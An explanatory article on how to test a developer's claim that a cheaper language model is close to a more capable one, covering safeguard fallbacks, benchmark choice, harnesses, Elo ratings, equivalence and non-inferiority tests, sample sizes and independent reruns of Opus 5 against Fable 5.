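# Testing developers' claims that one AI model is close to a more capable one

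## What it means to say that one model is close to another

Companies that build large language models usually sell an expensive model with the best abilities and cheaper ones for everyday work. When a developer releases a new cheaper model, it often describes how close that model comes to the expensive one. For example, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026, it wrote in *Introducing Claude Opus 5* that the model "comes close to the frontier intelligence of Claude Fable 5 at half the price". Fable 5 was then the most capable model that Anthropic offered to the general public. In a claim like this, the candidate model is the one the developer calls close (here, Opus 5), and the reference model is the one it is compared with (here, Fable 5).

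Nobody can test a claim that one model is close to another without first deciding which versions to compare and with which safeguards, which tasks and test setup to use, how large a difference still counts as close, and how to measure the cost.

### Five things to fix

**Versions and safeguards.** "Fable 5" is the name of a model plus a set of filters. Anthropic launched it alongside Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, which only selected partners can use. In Fable 5, separate AI systems screen each request. At the launch in June 2026, if they flagged a request as related to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, which is called a fallback. A chemist who asked Fable 5 about a reaction could therefore have received an answer from Opus 4.8. When Opus 5 came out, Anthropic redirected the blocked biology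 requests to it, so a tester comparing Opus 5 with Fable 5 on those questions may end up comparing Opus 5 with itself.

How blocked requests are scored can determine the result of a comparison between models. The DeepLearning.AI article *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI measured Fable 5 at 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that were blocked. When every refusal counted as a failure, the score was 55.56%. A model that scored 75% would be 18 points behind Fable 5 under the first method and 19 points ahead under the second.

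A claim that two models are close also depends on which model and version it names. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5 with efficiency, safety improvements* (2026) describes Opus 5 as approaching the output quality of Mythos 5. This is a different claim from being close to Fable 5, because Anthropic puts Opus 5 substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting software vulnerabilities. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Fable 5 had a successor within six weeks, so "close to Fable" without a version number soon meant something else.

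**Tasks.** A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. One example is GDPval-AA, run by the independent evaluator Artificial Analysis, which has 220 pieces of professional work from 44 occupations. One task is to draw a one-page stage plot for a touring band, showing every microphone and monitor. Each benchmark samples a domain, a broad kind of work such as coding, science or knowledge work. "Frontier intelligence" doesn't specify a domain, and the choice of domain can change which model scores higher. By SiliconANGLE's count, Opus 5 scored above Fable 5 on eight of the 13 benchmarks that Anthropic compared. A developer who picks the benchmarks can therefore partly determine how close two models appear. The AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan, in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024), described this as the easiest way to make a model look good.

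The comparison also needs a fixed scoring rule. For some tasks, a program can check the answer. For a stage plot, a grader might use a rubric, which is a list of criteria such as whether the drummer has a microphone and whether the bass player has a monitor. The rubrics in one legal benchmark have 44 to 90 criteria per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. A judge can also compare two models' stage plots and choose the better one. The Elo system, which comes from chess, turns many such comparisons into one rating per model. On GDPval-AA, Opus 5 had a rating of 1861 at its release and Fable 5 had 1747.

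A model's score can depend on its harness, which is the software around it in a test, including its prompts, tools, memory and limits on turns or time. For GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis uses a harness called Stirrup, which gives the model a computer to run code on and at most 250 turns, and makes it summarize its progress when its memory fills up. On FrontierBench, a test of technical work at the command line, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 34.4% in OpenAI's Codex harness and 37.5% in a simpler one called mini-SWE-agent, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5. Different operators ran the two tests, so the harness may not explain all of the difference.

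The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Anthropic's documentation page *Effort* lists five levels, from "low" to "max", which change how many tokens (the word fragments by which developers bill) the model spends on reasoning, text and tool use. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) reports a gap of 407 Elo points on GDPval-AA between Opus 5 at low effort and at max effort. That gap is more than three times Opus 5's lead over Fable 5. Anthropic's summary table shows Opus 5 mostly at max effort, but the default for customers is "high", two levels lower, so customers who keep the default are using a somewhat different product from the one in the table.

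Before seeing the results of a test, someone has to set the largest difference between the two models that still counts as close. Statisticians call this the equivalence margin. Anthropic's sentence doesn't give one. The nearest thing in the announcement is a statement that Opus 5 came "within 0.5%" of Fable 5's best score on one coding benchmark, CursorBench. That could mean half a percentage point, or half a percent of Fable 5's score, which would be 0.3 points if the score were 60%. The difference is small here, but at the same score, "within 10%" could mean 10 points or 6.

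The claim that Opus 5 is half the price of Fable 5 is correct for list prices. Opus 5 costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, and Fable 5 costs $10 and $50. But the cost of a job also depends on how many tokens the model uses, so the saving is smaller if the cheaper model needs more of them. Artificial Analysis ran both models at max effort on its Intelligence Index, which combines results on many benchmarks into a single number, and found an average cost per task of $2.03 for Opus 5 and $2.75 for Fable 5, a saving of 26%. On CursorBench, Anthropic did find that Opus 5 cost half as much per task.

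### Four meanings of "close"

Calling two models "close" can mean at least four things: they have similar average scores, they have similar scores in every domain, they succeed on the same tasks, or they are equally useful to a buyer. To see how the first three differ, suppose a tester gives two models 100 coding tasks and 100 science tasks.

| Tasks solved | Coding | Science | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
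| Reference model | 90 | 50 | 140 |
| Candidate model | 70 | 70 | 140 |
| Both models | 65 | 40 | 105 |
| Reference model only | 25 | 10 | 35 |
| Candidate model only | 5 | 30 | 35 |

Both models average 70%, so a headline could truthfully call them equal, but the candidate is 20 points behind in coding and 20 points ahead in science. A software company that relied on the headline would overestimate the candidate's usefulness for its work, while a laboratory would underestimate it.

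The lower rows matter to anyone who already uses the reference model. Of the 140 tasks the reference model solved, the candidate fails 35, or a quarter. A company that switches will see a quarter of its working jobs break, while some jobs that never worked will start working. This could happen even if the models had identical scores in each domain, since two models can each solve 70 coding tasks without solving the same 70. Some of the disagreement would be chance, because a model often fails on a second run at a task it solved on the first. The fair standard is therefore how often two runs of the reference model agree with each other.

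Real models have shown the same pattern. Chan compares two older systems on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 academic subjects. Google's PaLM scored 69.6% and OpenAI's code-davinci-002 scored 65%. PaLM was ahead in most categories, but the OpenAI model was substantially better at coding and mathematics, and Chan argues that this made it more useful for most purposes.

A model can be more or less useful to a buyer than its test scores suggest. In a post on the arrival of Opus 5 in the programming tool Claude Code, included in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5 Is Highly Capable, But Is No Mythos*, Adam Wolff said he still used Fable for bigger, longer-running projects and used Opus 5 at medium effort for quick code changes. One person's habit is weak evidence about the models, but an average over short tasks would miss this kind of difference. Other differences favor Opus 5, the cheaper model.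 Anthropic keeps all traffic to Fable 5 for 30 days as a safety measure, but has no such requirement for general access to Opus 5. For a law firm with strict confidentiality rules, this could matter more than several points on any benchmark.

### Ways to measure the distance

Most announcements give the distance in percentage points, which are easy to read but don't show where on the scale the two scores lie. A move from 50% to 52% and a move from 96% to 98% are both two points, but the first reduces failures from 50 in 100 to 48, while the second halves them. The possible gap also depends on headroom, the room left between the best scores and the maximum, and a benchmark with little headroom is called saturated. Anthropic measured Opus 5 at 96.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems. No model can beat that by more than four points, so a small gap at the top of this test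 is close to guaranteed.

The ratio of two models' failure rates partly measures how close they are. A model that fails 4% of the time leaves a buyer with twice as many failures to check and fix as one that fails 2% of the time. But the ratio doesn't show how many failures each model had. Two failures in 500 against one in 500 is also a ratio of two, and that difference may be due to luck or a faulty test question.

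Elo points have a fixed translation into expected results. Under the standard formula, a model that leads by *d* points should score, on average,

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

per comparison, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. Opus 5 led Fable 5 on GDPval-AA by 114 points. Dividing 114 by 400 gives 0.285, and 10 to the power of −0.285 is about 0.52. The expected score is then 1 / 1.52, or about 66%: judges should prefer the work of Opus 5 roughly two times in three. As a check, Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.6 Takes Lead in Agentic Real-World Knowledge Tasks* (2026) equates a lead of nearly 150 points with a win rate of about 70%, and the formula agrees.

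The formula does not measure how much better the preferred work was. A model whose reports are always slightly neater can win nearly every comparison and build up a huge lead with work of almost the same value. Artificial Analysis counts each tie as half a win for both sides, so a score of 66% could come from 66 wins and 34 losses, or from 32 wins and 68 ties. Most people would call the models close only in the second case. The ratings also have no fixed zero, so only differences within one version of the benchmark are meaningful. Opus 5 had 1861 points in version 2 and has 1730 in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, which sets a DeepSeek model at 1600 and measures the others relative to it.

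Lag is the number of months between the reference model's release and a candidate reaching the same level. Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and Opus 5 in late July, so if the two are level, the lag is under two months. Months are easy to understand, but three months of fast progress can cover a larger difference in ability than a year of slow progress. The lag also depends on release dates, which developers choose for commercial as well as technical reasons.

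The last measure holds the score constant and compares what each model costs to reach it. It can make Opus 5 look better than a comparison at full effort does. On AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of long office projects, Opus 5 at max effort cost only 20% less per task than Fable 5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026). At high effort, Opus 5 still had a higher rating than Fable 5 (1606 against 1574), and The Decoder gives its cost as $10.41 per task against $22.30, which is less than half. This measure leaves out tasks that the cheaper model cannot do at any price, so the saving doesn't matter to a buyer who was paying for the reference model to do those tasks.

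### Who relies on the claim

A buyer who wrongly believes that the candidate is close gets a model that fails at part of the work, and may learn this only after moving everything over. The opposite mistake is less dramatic, but the buyer keeps paying for the reference model, sometimes at more than twice the cost per task, for results the cheaper one could have delivered.

Researchers often need thousands of runs and cannot afford the most expensive model for all of them, so they use a cheaper one as a stand-in. If the stand-in behaves differently on the tasks in question, their findings will not apply to the model they wanted to study. If they doubt the stand-in too much, they spend more than they need to or don't run the experiment at all.

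A regulator has to watch how quickly dangerous abilities spread to cheaper and more widely available models. For this purpose, missing a candidate that is close to the stronger model is worse than wrongly flagging one that is not. Rules written for the strongest models may not cover a candidate that was missed, whereas a false alarm puts unnecessary burdens on a model.

The developer's own safety staff also use the comparison to help decide how thoroughly to test a model. Anthropic judged Opus 5 to be "not more capable overall" than Fable 5, and its general policy is that it may omit the most laborious investigations for some models that do not push the frontier. These include trials of how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. Safety staff have to worry that the candidate is stronger than the developer claims, whereas a buyer worries that it is weaker. An average is a poor way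 to catch that mistake, because a candidate can match the reference model overall and still exceed it in the one skill that could do serious harm.

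## How to show statistically that two models are close

A benchmark contains only a sample of the tasks that a buyer or researcher cares about. With a different sample of the same kind of tasks, both models' scores would change a little, and so would the gap between them. A claim that two models are close is about the true gap, meaning the gap on all tasks of that kind, which a benchmark can only estimate.

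Suppose a tester gives both models the same 100 coding tasks and gets these results:

| | Candidate solves | Candidate fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solves | 60 | 12 | 72 |
| Reference fails | 8 | 20 | 28 |
| Total | 68 | 32 | 100 |

The reference model scores 72% and the candidate 68%. Before the test, the tester decided that a gap of less than 5 points would count as close. The measured gap is 4 points, but that doesn't show that the true gap is below 5.

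### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

An ordinary significance test assumes that the true gap is zero and calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the measured one. For tasks that a model either solves or fails, the standard version is McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks on which the two models differ. In the example, the models differ on 20 tasks, split 12 to 8. A fair coin tossed 20 times splits at least that unevenly about half the time, so the p-value is 0.50, far above the usual threshold of 0.05.

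A developer could truthfully report "no significant difference" from this test, even though the data would also be unsurprising if the reference model were really 10 points ahead. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains that a non-significant result can mean either that there is no meaningful difference or that the test was too small or too noisy to detect one. Non-significance is therefore a bad standard for closeness, because a weaker test is more likely to produce it. With only five tasks, for example, McNemar's exact test cannot reach significance at the 0.05 level even if the reference model solves all five and the candidate solves none.

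Medical researchers have often mistaken the lack of a significant difference for equivalence. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* describes a review by Greene and colleagues of 88 medical reports from the 1990s that investigated or concluded equivalence. In 59 of them, the researchers claimed equivalence on this basis. Only 23% of the reports used a suitable test with a margin set in advance.

Large tests can also mislead, by detecting differences too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026) compares how well 12 models solve puzzles in English and in Korean. McNemar's test found a difference between the languages for four of the models, but none of these differences was larger than 4.8 points, so the scores still counted as equivalent under the 10-point margin.

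### Equivalence and non-inferiority

The right tests start from the assumption that the models are not close, which the data then have to rule out. Let *g* be the true gap (the reference model's success rate minus the candidate's) and *m* the equivalence margin. An equivalence test sets these two hypotheses against each other:

- Not close: *g* ≤ −*m* or *g* ≥ *m*
- Close: −*m* < *g* < *m*

The usual method is two one-sided tests, often shortened to TOST, which Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains for psychologists. One test tries to rule out that the candidate is ahead by *m* or more, and the other that it is behind by *m* or more. If *ĝ* is the measured gap and SE its standard error (roughly, how far the measured gap typically lands from the true one), then both of these must hold:

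(*ĝ* + *m*) / SE > 1.645 and (*ĝ* − *m*) / SE < −1.645

A standard normal variable exceeds 1.645 only 5% of the time, so if the true gap is at least as large as the margin, the tester will declare the models close at most 5% of the time.

An easier way to apply the same rule is to calculate the 90% confidence interval, *ĝ* ± 1.645 × SE, and check whether all of it lies between −*m* and *m*. The interval is 90% rather than the usual 95% because each of the two tests allows a 5% chance of error at its own end. Some guides, such as *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), are stricter and recommend the 95% interval.

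A buyer doesn't usually mind if the cheaper model turns out to be better. A non-inferiority test therefore checks only whether the candidate falls short by too much:

- Unacceptably worse: *g* ≥ *m*
- Not worse by as much as the margin: *g* < *m*

The candidate passes if the upper end of the same interval, *ĝ* + 1.645 × SE, is below *m*. A candidate that is 10 points better than the reference model would fail a 5-point equivalence test but could pass this one.

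"Close at half the price" is most naturally read as a non-inferiority claim with a second condition about cost. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) defines an "efficiency gain" similarly, requiring that the method be non-inferior and that the data also show it uses less of at least one resource. A safety claim that the candidate is no more capable than the reference model requires the test in the opposite direction.

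### The standard error of a paired comparison

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out how to calculate the standard error when two language models answer the same questions. Give each task a difference: +1 if only the reference model solves it, −1 if only the candidate does, and 0 if they have the same result. Call the number of +1s *b*, the number of −1s *c* and the number of tasks *n*. The measured gap is the average difference:

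*ĝ* = (*b* − *c*) / *n*

The variance of a set of numbers is the average of their squares minus the square of their average. The square is 1 for the *b* + *c* tasks on which the models differ and 0 for the rest, so

variance = (*b* + *c*) / *n* − *ĝ*²

SE (paired) = √(variance / *n*)

In the example, the variance is 0.20 − 0.04² = 0.1984. Dividing by 100 and taking the square root gives 0.0445, or about 4.5 points. (Miller divides by *n* − 1 rather than *n* when calculating the variance, which hardly matters with 100 tasks.)

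The unpaired formula treats the two scores as if each model had received its own random set of tasks. With success rates *p*<sub>R</sub> and *p*<sub>C</sub>, it is

SE (unpaired) = √([*p*<sub>R</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>R</sub>) + *p*<sub>C</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>C</sub>)] / *n*)

For scores of 72% and 68%, the unpaired standard error is √((0.2016 + 0.2176) / 100), or about 6.5 points. It is larger than the paired one because it ignores the covariance, which measures how far the two models tend to succeed on the same tasks. Both models solved 60% of the tasks, whereas two unrelated models with these scores would both solve 0.72 × 0.68, or about 49%. The covariance is the difference, 0.1104. Subtracting it twice from the unpaired variance of 0.4192 gives the paired variance of 0.1984.

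Without pairing, the tester would need about 2.1 times as many tasks for the same precision. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) found a similar ratio for real models. In 40 comparisons among five open models on four benchmarks, the unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many questions. But pairing requires each model's result on every task. An outsider who has only two published averages must use the unpaired formula and accept a wider interval than pairing would give.

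In the example, the paired 90% interval is 4 ± 1.645 × 4.45, which runs from about −3 to 11 points. Its upper end is above 5, so the candidate fails both the equivalence test and the non-inferiority test. These data would support a claim of closeness only with a margin of more than 11 points. The candidate would have failed the equivalence test even if the models had scored exactly the same, because the interval is almost 15 points wide and the range from −5 to 5 is only 10.

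Failing the test does not show that the models are far apart. Lakens distinguishes four possible outcomes when a researcher tests for both a difference and equivalence. With a 5-point margin, they could look like this:

| Measured gap | Standard error | 90% interval | Significantly different? | Shown to be close? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | −1.1 to 2.1 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.4 to 4.6 | Yes | Yes |
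| 8 | 1.0 | 6.4 to 9.6 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 4.45 | −3.3 to 11.3 | No | No |

The last row is the 100-task example. The only honest conclusion from it is that the tester needs more data.

### How to choose the margin

In trials that compare a new drug with an established one, the margin should be smaller than the advantage the established drug has reliably shown over a placebo, according to *Equivalence and noninferiority trials*. Otherwise a drug that does nothing could pass. For language models, the counterpart of the placebo is the older or smaller model that a buyer could use instead. If Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 by 5 points on a benchmark, a margin of 6 points would let Opus 4.8 itself count as close to Fable 5.

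*Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) compares compressed coding models on 542 tasks with a margin of 3 points. This margin is smaller than the smallest improvement from moving from a 3-billion-parameter model to a 7-billion-parameter one, which was 5.2 points, so a candidate could not pass while being a whole model size worse.

The margin should also reflect how much harm failures would do. When the reference model rarely fails on a test, the same drop in points increases the number of failures by a larger factor. A company that cannot easily catch mistakes should therefore choose a smaller margin on such a test.

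Lakens suggests that researchers who have no practical or theoretical threshold use the smallest effect they have enough data to test. This is reasonable for a psychologist with a limited number of participants, but it would be a poor rule for a developer's claim, because a smaller test would give a wider margin even though the buyer's needs had not changed. With 100 tasks and two models whose results differ on one task in five, the margin would be about 13 percentage points.

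Published claims often include no margin. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 claims that a compressed model (a copy stored with less precise numbers so that it costs less to run) was about as good as the original. None included a margin set in advance. Six included a number, but it was a result, such as the share of the original's score that the compressed model had kept. None came with task-by-task results, so a reader could not choose a margin and run the paired test. Singh doesn't call any of the claims false, and some may well be right.

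### How many tasks a test needs

The number of tasks depends on the margin, on how often the models differ and on the power, which is the chance that the test will succeed if the models really are close. Suppose the true gap is zero, the models differ on one task in five, the margin is 5 points and the tester wants 80% power. For equivalence, the formula in Lakens becomes

*n* = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.20 / 0.05² ≈ 685 tasks

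The 0.20 is the share of tasks on which the models differ, which equals the variance when the gap is zero. The 1.282 comes from the 20% chance of failure that the tester accepts. Either of the two one-sided tests can fail, so each gets half of that chance, and a standard normal variable exceeds 1.282 10% of the time. In a non-inferiority test only one test can fail, so it gets the whole 20%, and 0.842 replaces 1.282:

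*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.20 / 0.05² ≈ 495 tasks

Halving the margin to 2.5 points quadruples both numbers. They also rise if the candidate is slightly worse than the stronger model. With the 5-point margin, a candidate that is truly 2 points behind is only 3 points inside the margin, and either test needs about 1,370 tasks. If it is 4 points behind, either test needs about 12,300. A benchmark with a few hundred tasks can therefore have little chance of showing that a candidate is close, even when its true gap is within the margin.

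A harder benchmark can need fewer questions to show that two models are close. Singh examined 1,707 comparisons between an original model and a compressed copy, and found that the two typically differed on 14% of questions on MMLU but only 4.8% on the harder GPQA. For a 2-point margin, Singh calculates that an equivalence test needs 2,164 questions on MMLU and 749 on GPQA. These numbers are too low for 80% power because Singh's formula uses 0.842 where Lakens uses 1.282. They give only about a 60% chance that both one-sided tests succeed. With Lakens's value, the test needs about 3,000 questions on MMLU and 1,040 on GPQA. Two separately trained models probably differ on more questions than a model and its compressed copy, so comparing them would take even more questions.

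Most of the comparisons that Singh collected were inconclusive at a 2-point margin. The data showed neither a significant difference nor equivalence in 69% of those from a leaderboard of 2023-era models and in 78% of a newer set from one vendor. Models with equal scores can still differ on many questions. In 145 comparisons the compressed model scored exactly the same as the original, but in 128 of these it got different questions right.

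### Repeated runs and related tasks

To account for run-to-run variation, Miller splits the variance of a score into the part that comes from which questions are in the benchmark and the part that comes from randomness in the model's answers. If a tester runs each question *K* times and averages the results, the second part falls by a factor of *K* and the first stays the same.

Miller gives an example in which a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Two runs per question then reduce the total variance by a third and four runs by half, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two-thirds. In a related example with 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, the smallest gap that a paired test can reliably detect is 13.2 points with one run per question and 7.5 points with ten.

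The tester must average the runs for each question before calculating the standard error. Treating ten runs of 198 questions as 1,980 independent questions would make the interval much too narrow. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes a trial for deciding how many runs to do, in which a model answers 100 randomly chosen questions ten times each. Once the randomness left after averaging is small compared with the variation between questions, further runs add little. Miller warns against lowering the model's temperature setting to make the answers less random, because this changes the model's behavior and can increase the variation between questions.

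Another useful check is to compare a model with itself. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) calls this a null test and uses it to study how further training changes a model's behavior. The average difference between two sets of answers from the same model should be zero, so any measured difference is noise. If two runs of the reference model differed on 15 of the 100 coding tasks, and the reference model and the candidate differed on 20, much of the difference between the two models could be noise.

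Related tasks cause a different problem. A benchmark may contain 20 coding tasks from one software project, or 15 questions about the same text. If a model happens to know the project well, it will probably do well on many of the 20, so they provide less information than 20 tasks from different projects. Statisticians call such groups clusters. Miller's paired and clustered standard error is equivalent to

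SE (clustered) = (1 / *n*) × √(sum over clusters of *S*²)

where *S* is the total, within one cluster, of each task's difference minus the average difference *ĝ*. If the tasks in a cluster tend to favor the same model, their deviations add up before the squaring and the standard error grows. If the tasks are unrelated, the deviations mostly cancel.

The correction can be large. On DROP, a reading test with thousands of questions about 588 texts, Miller found that correcting for clustering raised the standard error of an Anthropic model's score from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On another reading test, RACE-H, the correction raised it by only about 10%.

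Clustering can also change a comparison between two models. Among the ten best models on a leaderboard for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, Kotawala found a gap of 6.6 points between fourth and fifth place. If the questions were independent, 432 of them would be enough to detect a gap that large with 80% power. With each subject treated as a cluster, the number rose to 13,621, more than the whole benchmark, because much of the gap came from a few subjects. Correcting for clustering is necessary if the claim is about academic knowledge in general, since other subjects might have favored the other model, but not if it is only about these 14 subjects. And 14 clusters are too few to estimate the correction precisely.

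### Comparing many models at once

A leaderboard with nine models contains 36 pairs, and testing each pair could show a difference that isn't there. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated four equally good models on 400 questions. Testing all six pairs at the 5% level produced at least one false difference 19% of the time. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, reduced this to 4%. Holm's method applies the same threshold to the smallest p-value, then relaxes it step by step for the others.

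Three reanalyses from 2026 show how many published rankings survive such checks:

| Reanalysis | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci* | Nine models, 14,042 MMLU questions | 3 of 8 gaps between neighboring ranks not significant after Holm's correction for 36 pairs |
| Mandujano Reyes | Six small open models, 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions | 5 of 15 pairs significantly different, and 3 after correction |
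| Kotawala | Ten leading models on a leaderboard, 12,032 MMLU-Pro questions | 4 of 9 gaps between neighboring ranks too small for the benchmark to detect with 80% power, and 6 with subjects as clusters |

Chandrahas had only the average scores published with Meta's Llama 3 models, so the test was unpaired. With task-by-task results, a paired test could be used, and fewer gaps could be non-significant. It is also unclear from the published table whether all nine models had the same test setup, and no statistical method can correct for differences in setup afterward.

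The lack of a significant difference does not show that two models are close. One of Chandrahas's three pairs was Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 89.9% and GPT-4o at 89.1%. The unpaired formula gives a standard error of about 0.37 points and a 90% interval for the difference of 0.2 to 1.4 points, so these scores do support closeness within 2 points. The top two models in Mandujano Reyes's data scored 29.1% and 27.8%. With a paired standard error of about 1.3 points, the 90% interval is about −0.8 to 3.4 points, which does not support closeness within 2 points. Correcting for more comparisons also makes more pairs "not significantly different" without adding evidence that they are close.

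### Claims that cover several domains

To support a claim that a candidate is close to the reference model in coding, science and knowledge work, a developer has to show that the candidate passes a separate test in each domain. An average across the three can hide a large gap in one of them.

The tester doesn't need a stricter threshold for these three tests. If the candidate really misses the margin in one domain, it has at most a 5% chance of passing there, and so at most a 5% chance of passing all three. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. The two one-sided tests for equivalence follow the same logic. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) explains that the result depends on the larger of their two p-values.

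But it is harder to pass three tests than one. If the tests are independent and each has 80% power, a candidate that is truly close in all three domains passes them all only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51% of the time. To get back to 80% overall, each test needs about 93% power. With the same 5-point margin and models that still differ on one task in five, the number of tasks needed per domain rises from 685 to about 950 for equivalence, and from 495 to about 770 for non-inferiority.

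A claim that the candidate leads the reference model in at least one domain does need a correction for multiple tests, such as Bonferroni's or Holm's, because a single lucky result is enough to support it. If two models are equally good in every domain, three independent tests at the 5% level will produce at least one false lead 14% of the time, and 13 tests will do so 49% of the time. Counting the benchmarks on which the candidate scores higher also gives only weak evidence of a lead. Opus 5 scored above Fable 5 on eight of 13 benchmarks, but a fair coin tossed 13 times comes up heads at least eight times in 29% of cases.

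## Developers' own results and what independent reruns confirm

Anthropic's main evidence that Opus 5 comes close to Fable 5 is a summary table in the system card, the technical document it published with the model. In 14 rows of that table, Anthropic gives a score for both models:

| Kind of work | Benchmark | Opus 5 | Fable 5 | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | SWE-bench Pro | 79.2 | 80.0 | Anthropic |
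| Coding | SWE-bench Multilingual | 89.5 | 86.6 | Anthropic |
| Coding | SWE-bench Multimodal | 59.4 | 54.1 | Anthropic |
| Coding | DeepSWE v1.1 | 68.8 | 69.7 | Anthropic |
| Coding | FrontierCode 1.1 | 53.4 | 53.5 | Cognition |
| Coding | FrontierBench v0.1 | 43.3 | 33.8 | Harbor |
| Knowledge work | GDPval-AA v2 (Elo) | 1861 | 1747 | Artificial Analysis |
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase (Elo) | 1720 | 1574 | Artificial Analysis |
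| Knowledge work | AutomationBench | 26.0 | 17.4 | Zapier |
| Computer use | OSWorld 2.0 | 70.6 | 66.1 | Anthropic |
| Web research | BrowseComp | 90.8 | 87.4 | Anthropic |
| Academic questions | Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 56.3 | 56.5 | Anthropic |
| Academic questions | Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 64.7 | 63.9 | Anthropic |
| Health | HealthBench Professional | 59.8 | 66.0 (Mythos 5) | Anthropic |

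Opus 5 leads in nine rows and Fable 5 in five. If the two rows for Humanity's Last Exam count as one benchmark on which the models split, Opus 5 leads on eight of 13, which matches SiliconANGLE's count. One of Fable 5's five leads, on HealthBench, is based on a score that belongs to Mythos 5. The other four are all smaller than one point.

### Opus 5 against Fable 5, domain by domain

Opus 5 and Fable 5 each lead in three of the six coding rows. Those rows do not include CursorBench, a test from the company behind the code editor Cursor, on which Opus 5 came within 0.5% of Fable 5's best score. Anthropic gives neither model's score in the text of the announcement and has no section on CursorBench in the system card.

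The largest coding gap is on FrontierBench, which has 74 tasks in areas such as computational biology, physics simulation and computer-aided design. Anthropic ran the test with a different harness and got 44.4% for Opus 5 and 33.7% for Fable 5, almost the same result as Harbor. In Anthropic's run, however, safety filters redirected part of the work to the weaker Opus 4.8 in 26% of Fable 5's attempts.

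On small benchmarks, chance can have a large effect on the gap between two models' scores. By the unpaired formula, the standard error of that gap could be as large as 6 points on DeepSWE, which has 113 tasks, and 8 points on FrontierBench. The true standard errors are probably lower because Anthropic and Harbor averaged several attempts at each task, but the summary table has no error bars. Although Fable 5 leads by 0.9 points on DeepSWE, the true gap could easily be several points in either direction.

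Opus 5 leads on all three knowledge-work benchmarks, so calling it "close" to Fable 5 understates its performance. On AutomationBench, it completes about 50% more tasks than Fable 5. This benchmark gives a model tasks in a simulated company with 47 apps and counts a task as passed only if every required change is correct. At medium effort, Opus 5 still passed 24% of tasks at less than half of Fable 5's cost. But both models fail about three-quarters of the tasks or more, so a company that wants to automate such work may find neither good enough. On OSWorld 2.0, where a model operates a computer with a mouse and keyboard, Anthropic reports that Opus 5 beat Fable 5's best result at just over a third of the cost.

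There is less evidence on science. Opus 5 and Fable 5 score within a point of each other, both with and without tools, on Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 very hard questions from dozens of academic subjects. For laboratory science, Anthropic's announcement compares Opus 5 only with its predecessor, Opus 4.8, so a buyer can't use those results to judge how far Opus 5 is from Fable 5. Opus 5 did better than Opus 4.8 on every life-science test, with gains of 10.2 points in organic chemistry and 7.7 points in predicting how mutations affect a protein.

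The system card partly fills this gap. It has no life-science scores for Fable 5, but it has scores for Mythos 5, which shares Fable 5's underlying model. Opus 5 scored higher than Mythos 5 on eight of the nine results, including organic chemistry (61.6% against 58.9%). Mythos 5 was better at finding and fixing errors in laboratory protocols (66.7% against 61.1%), where even Anthropic's smaller Sonnet 5 slightly outscored Opus 5. These results suggest that Opus 5 is close to Fable 5's underlying model on short scientific tasks, although Anthropic considers Mythos 5 stronger at long, autonomous biology research. They do not measure how Fable 5 performs with its biology filters on.

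Outsiders also cannot repeat many of these tests because Anthropic has not released them. Anthropic's two documents differ slightly on the gain over Opus 4.8 in organic chemistry, which is 11.2 points based on the scores in the system card but 10.2 in the other document.

### What outsiders found

Five of the 14 results in Anthropic's table came from other organizations. Opus 5 leads in four of those and is 0.1 points behind in the fifth, while the nine tests Anthropic ran split five to four between the two models. If Anthropic had tilted its own tests toward Opus 5, the model would probably have done better on those than on the others. This is only weak reassurance, because the other organizations mostly tested knowledge work and Anthropic mostly tested other things.

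Artificial Analysis also ran both models on its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports scores of 61 for Opus 5 and 60 for Fable 5. For comparison, the older Opus 4.8 scored 56, four points below Fable 5.

The two models also scored about the same on some individual tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, Artificial Analysis measured both at 53%. Anthropic's figures without tools were about three points higher for both models, so the gap was close to zero in both sets of results. The models also tied on CritPt, a test of physics research problems.

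A second independent index, which uses a different set of tests, also scores the models close together but ranks them in the opposite order. The research institute Epoch AI gave Opus 5 an overall score of 159 and Fable 5 a score of 161. On software engineering alone, both models scored 161.

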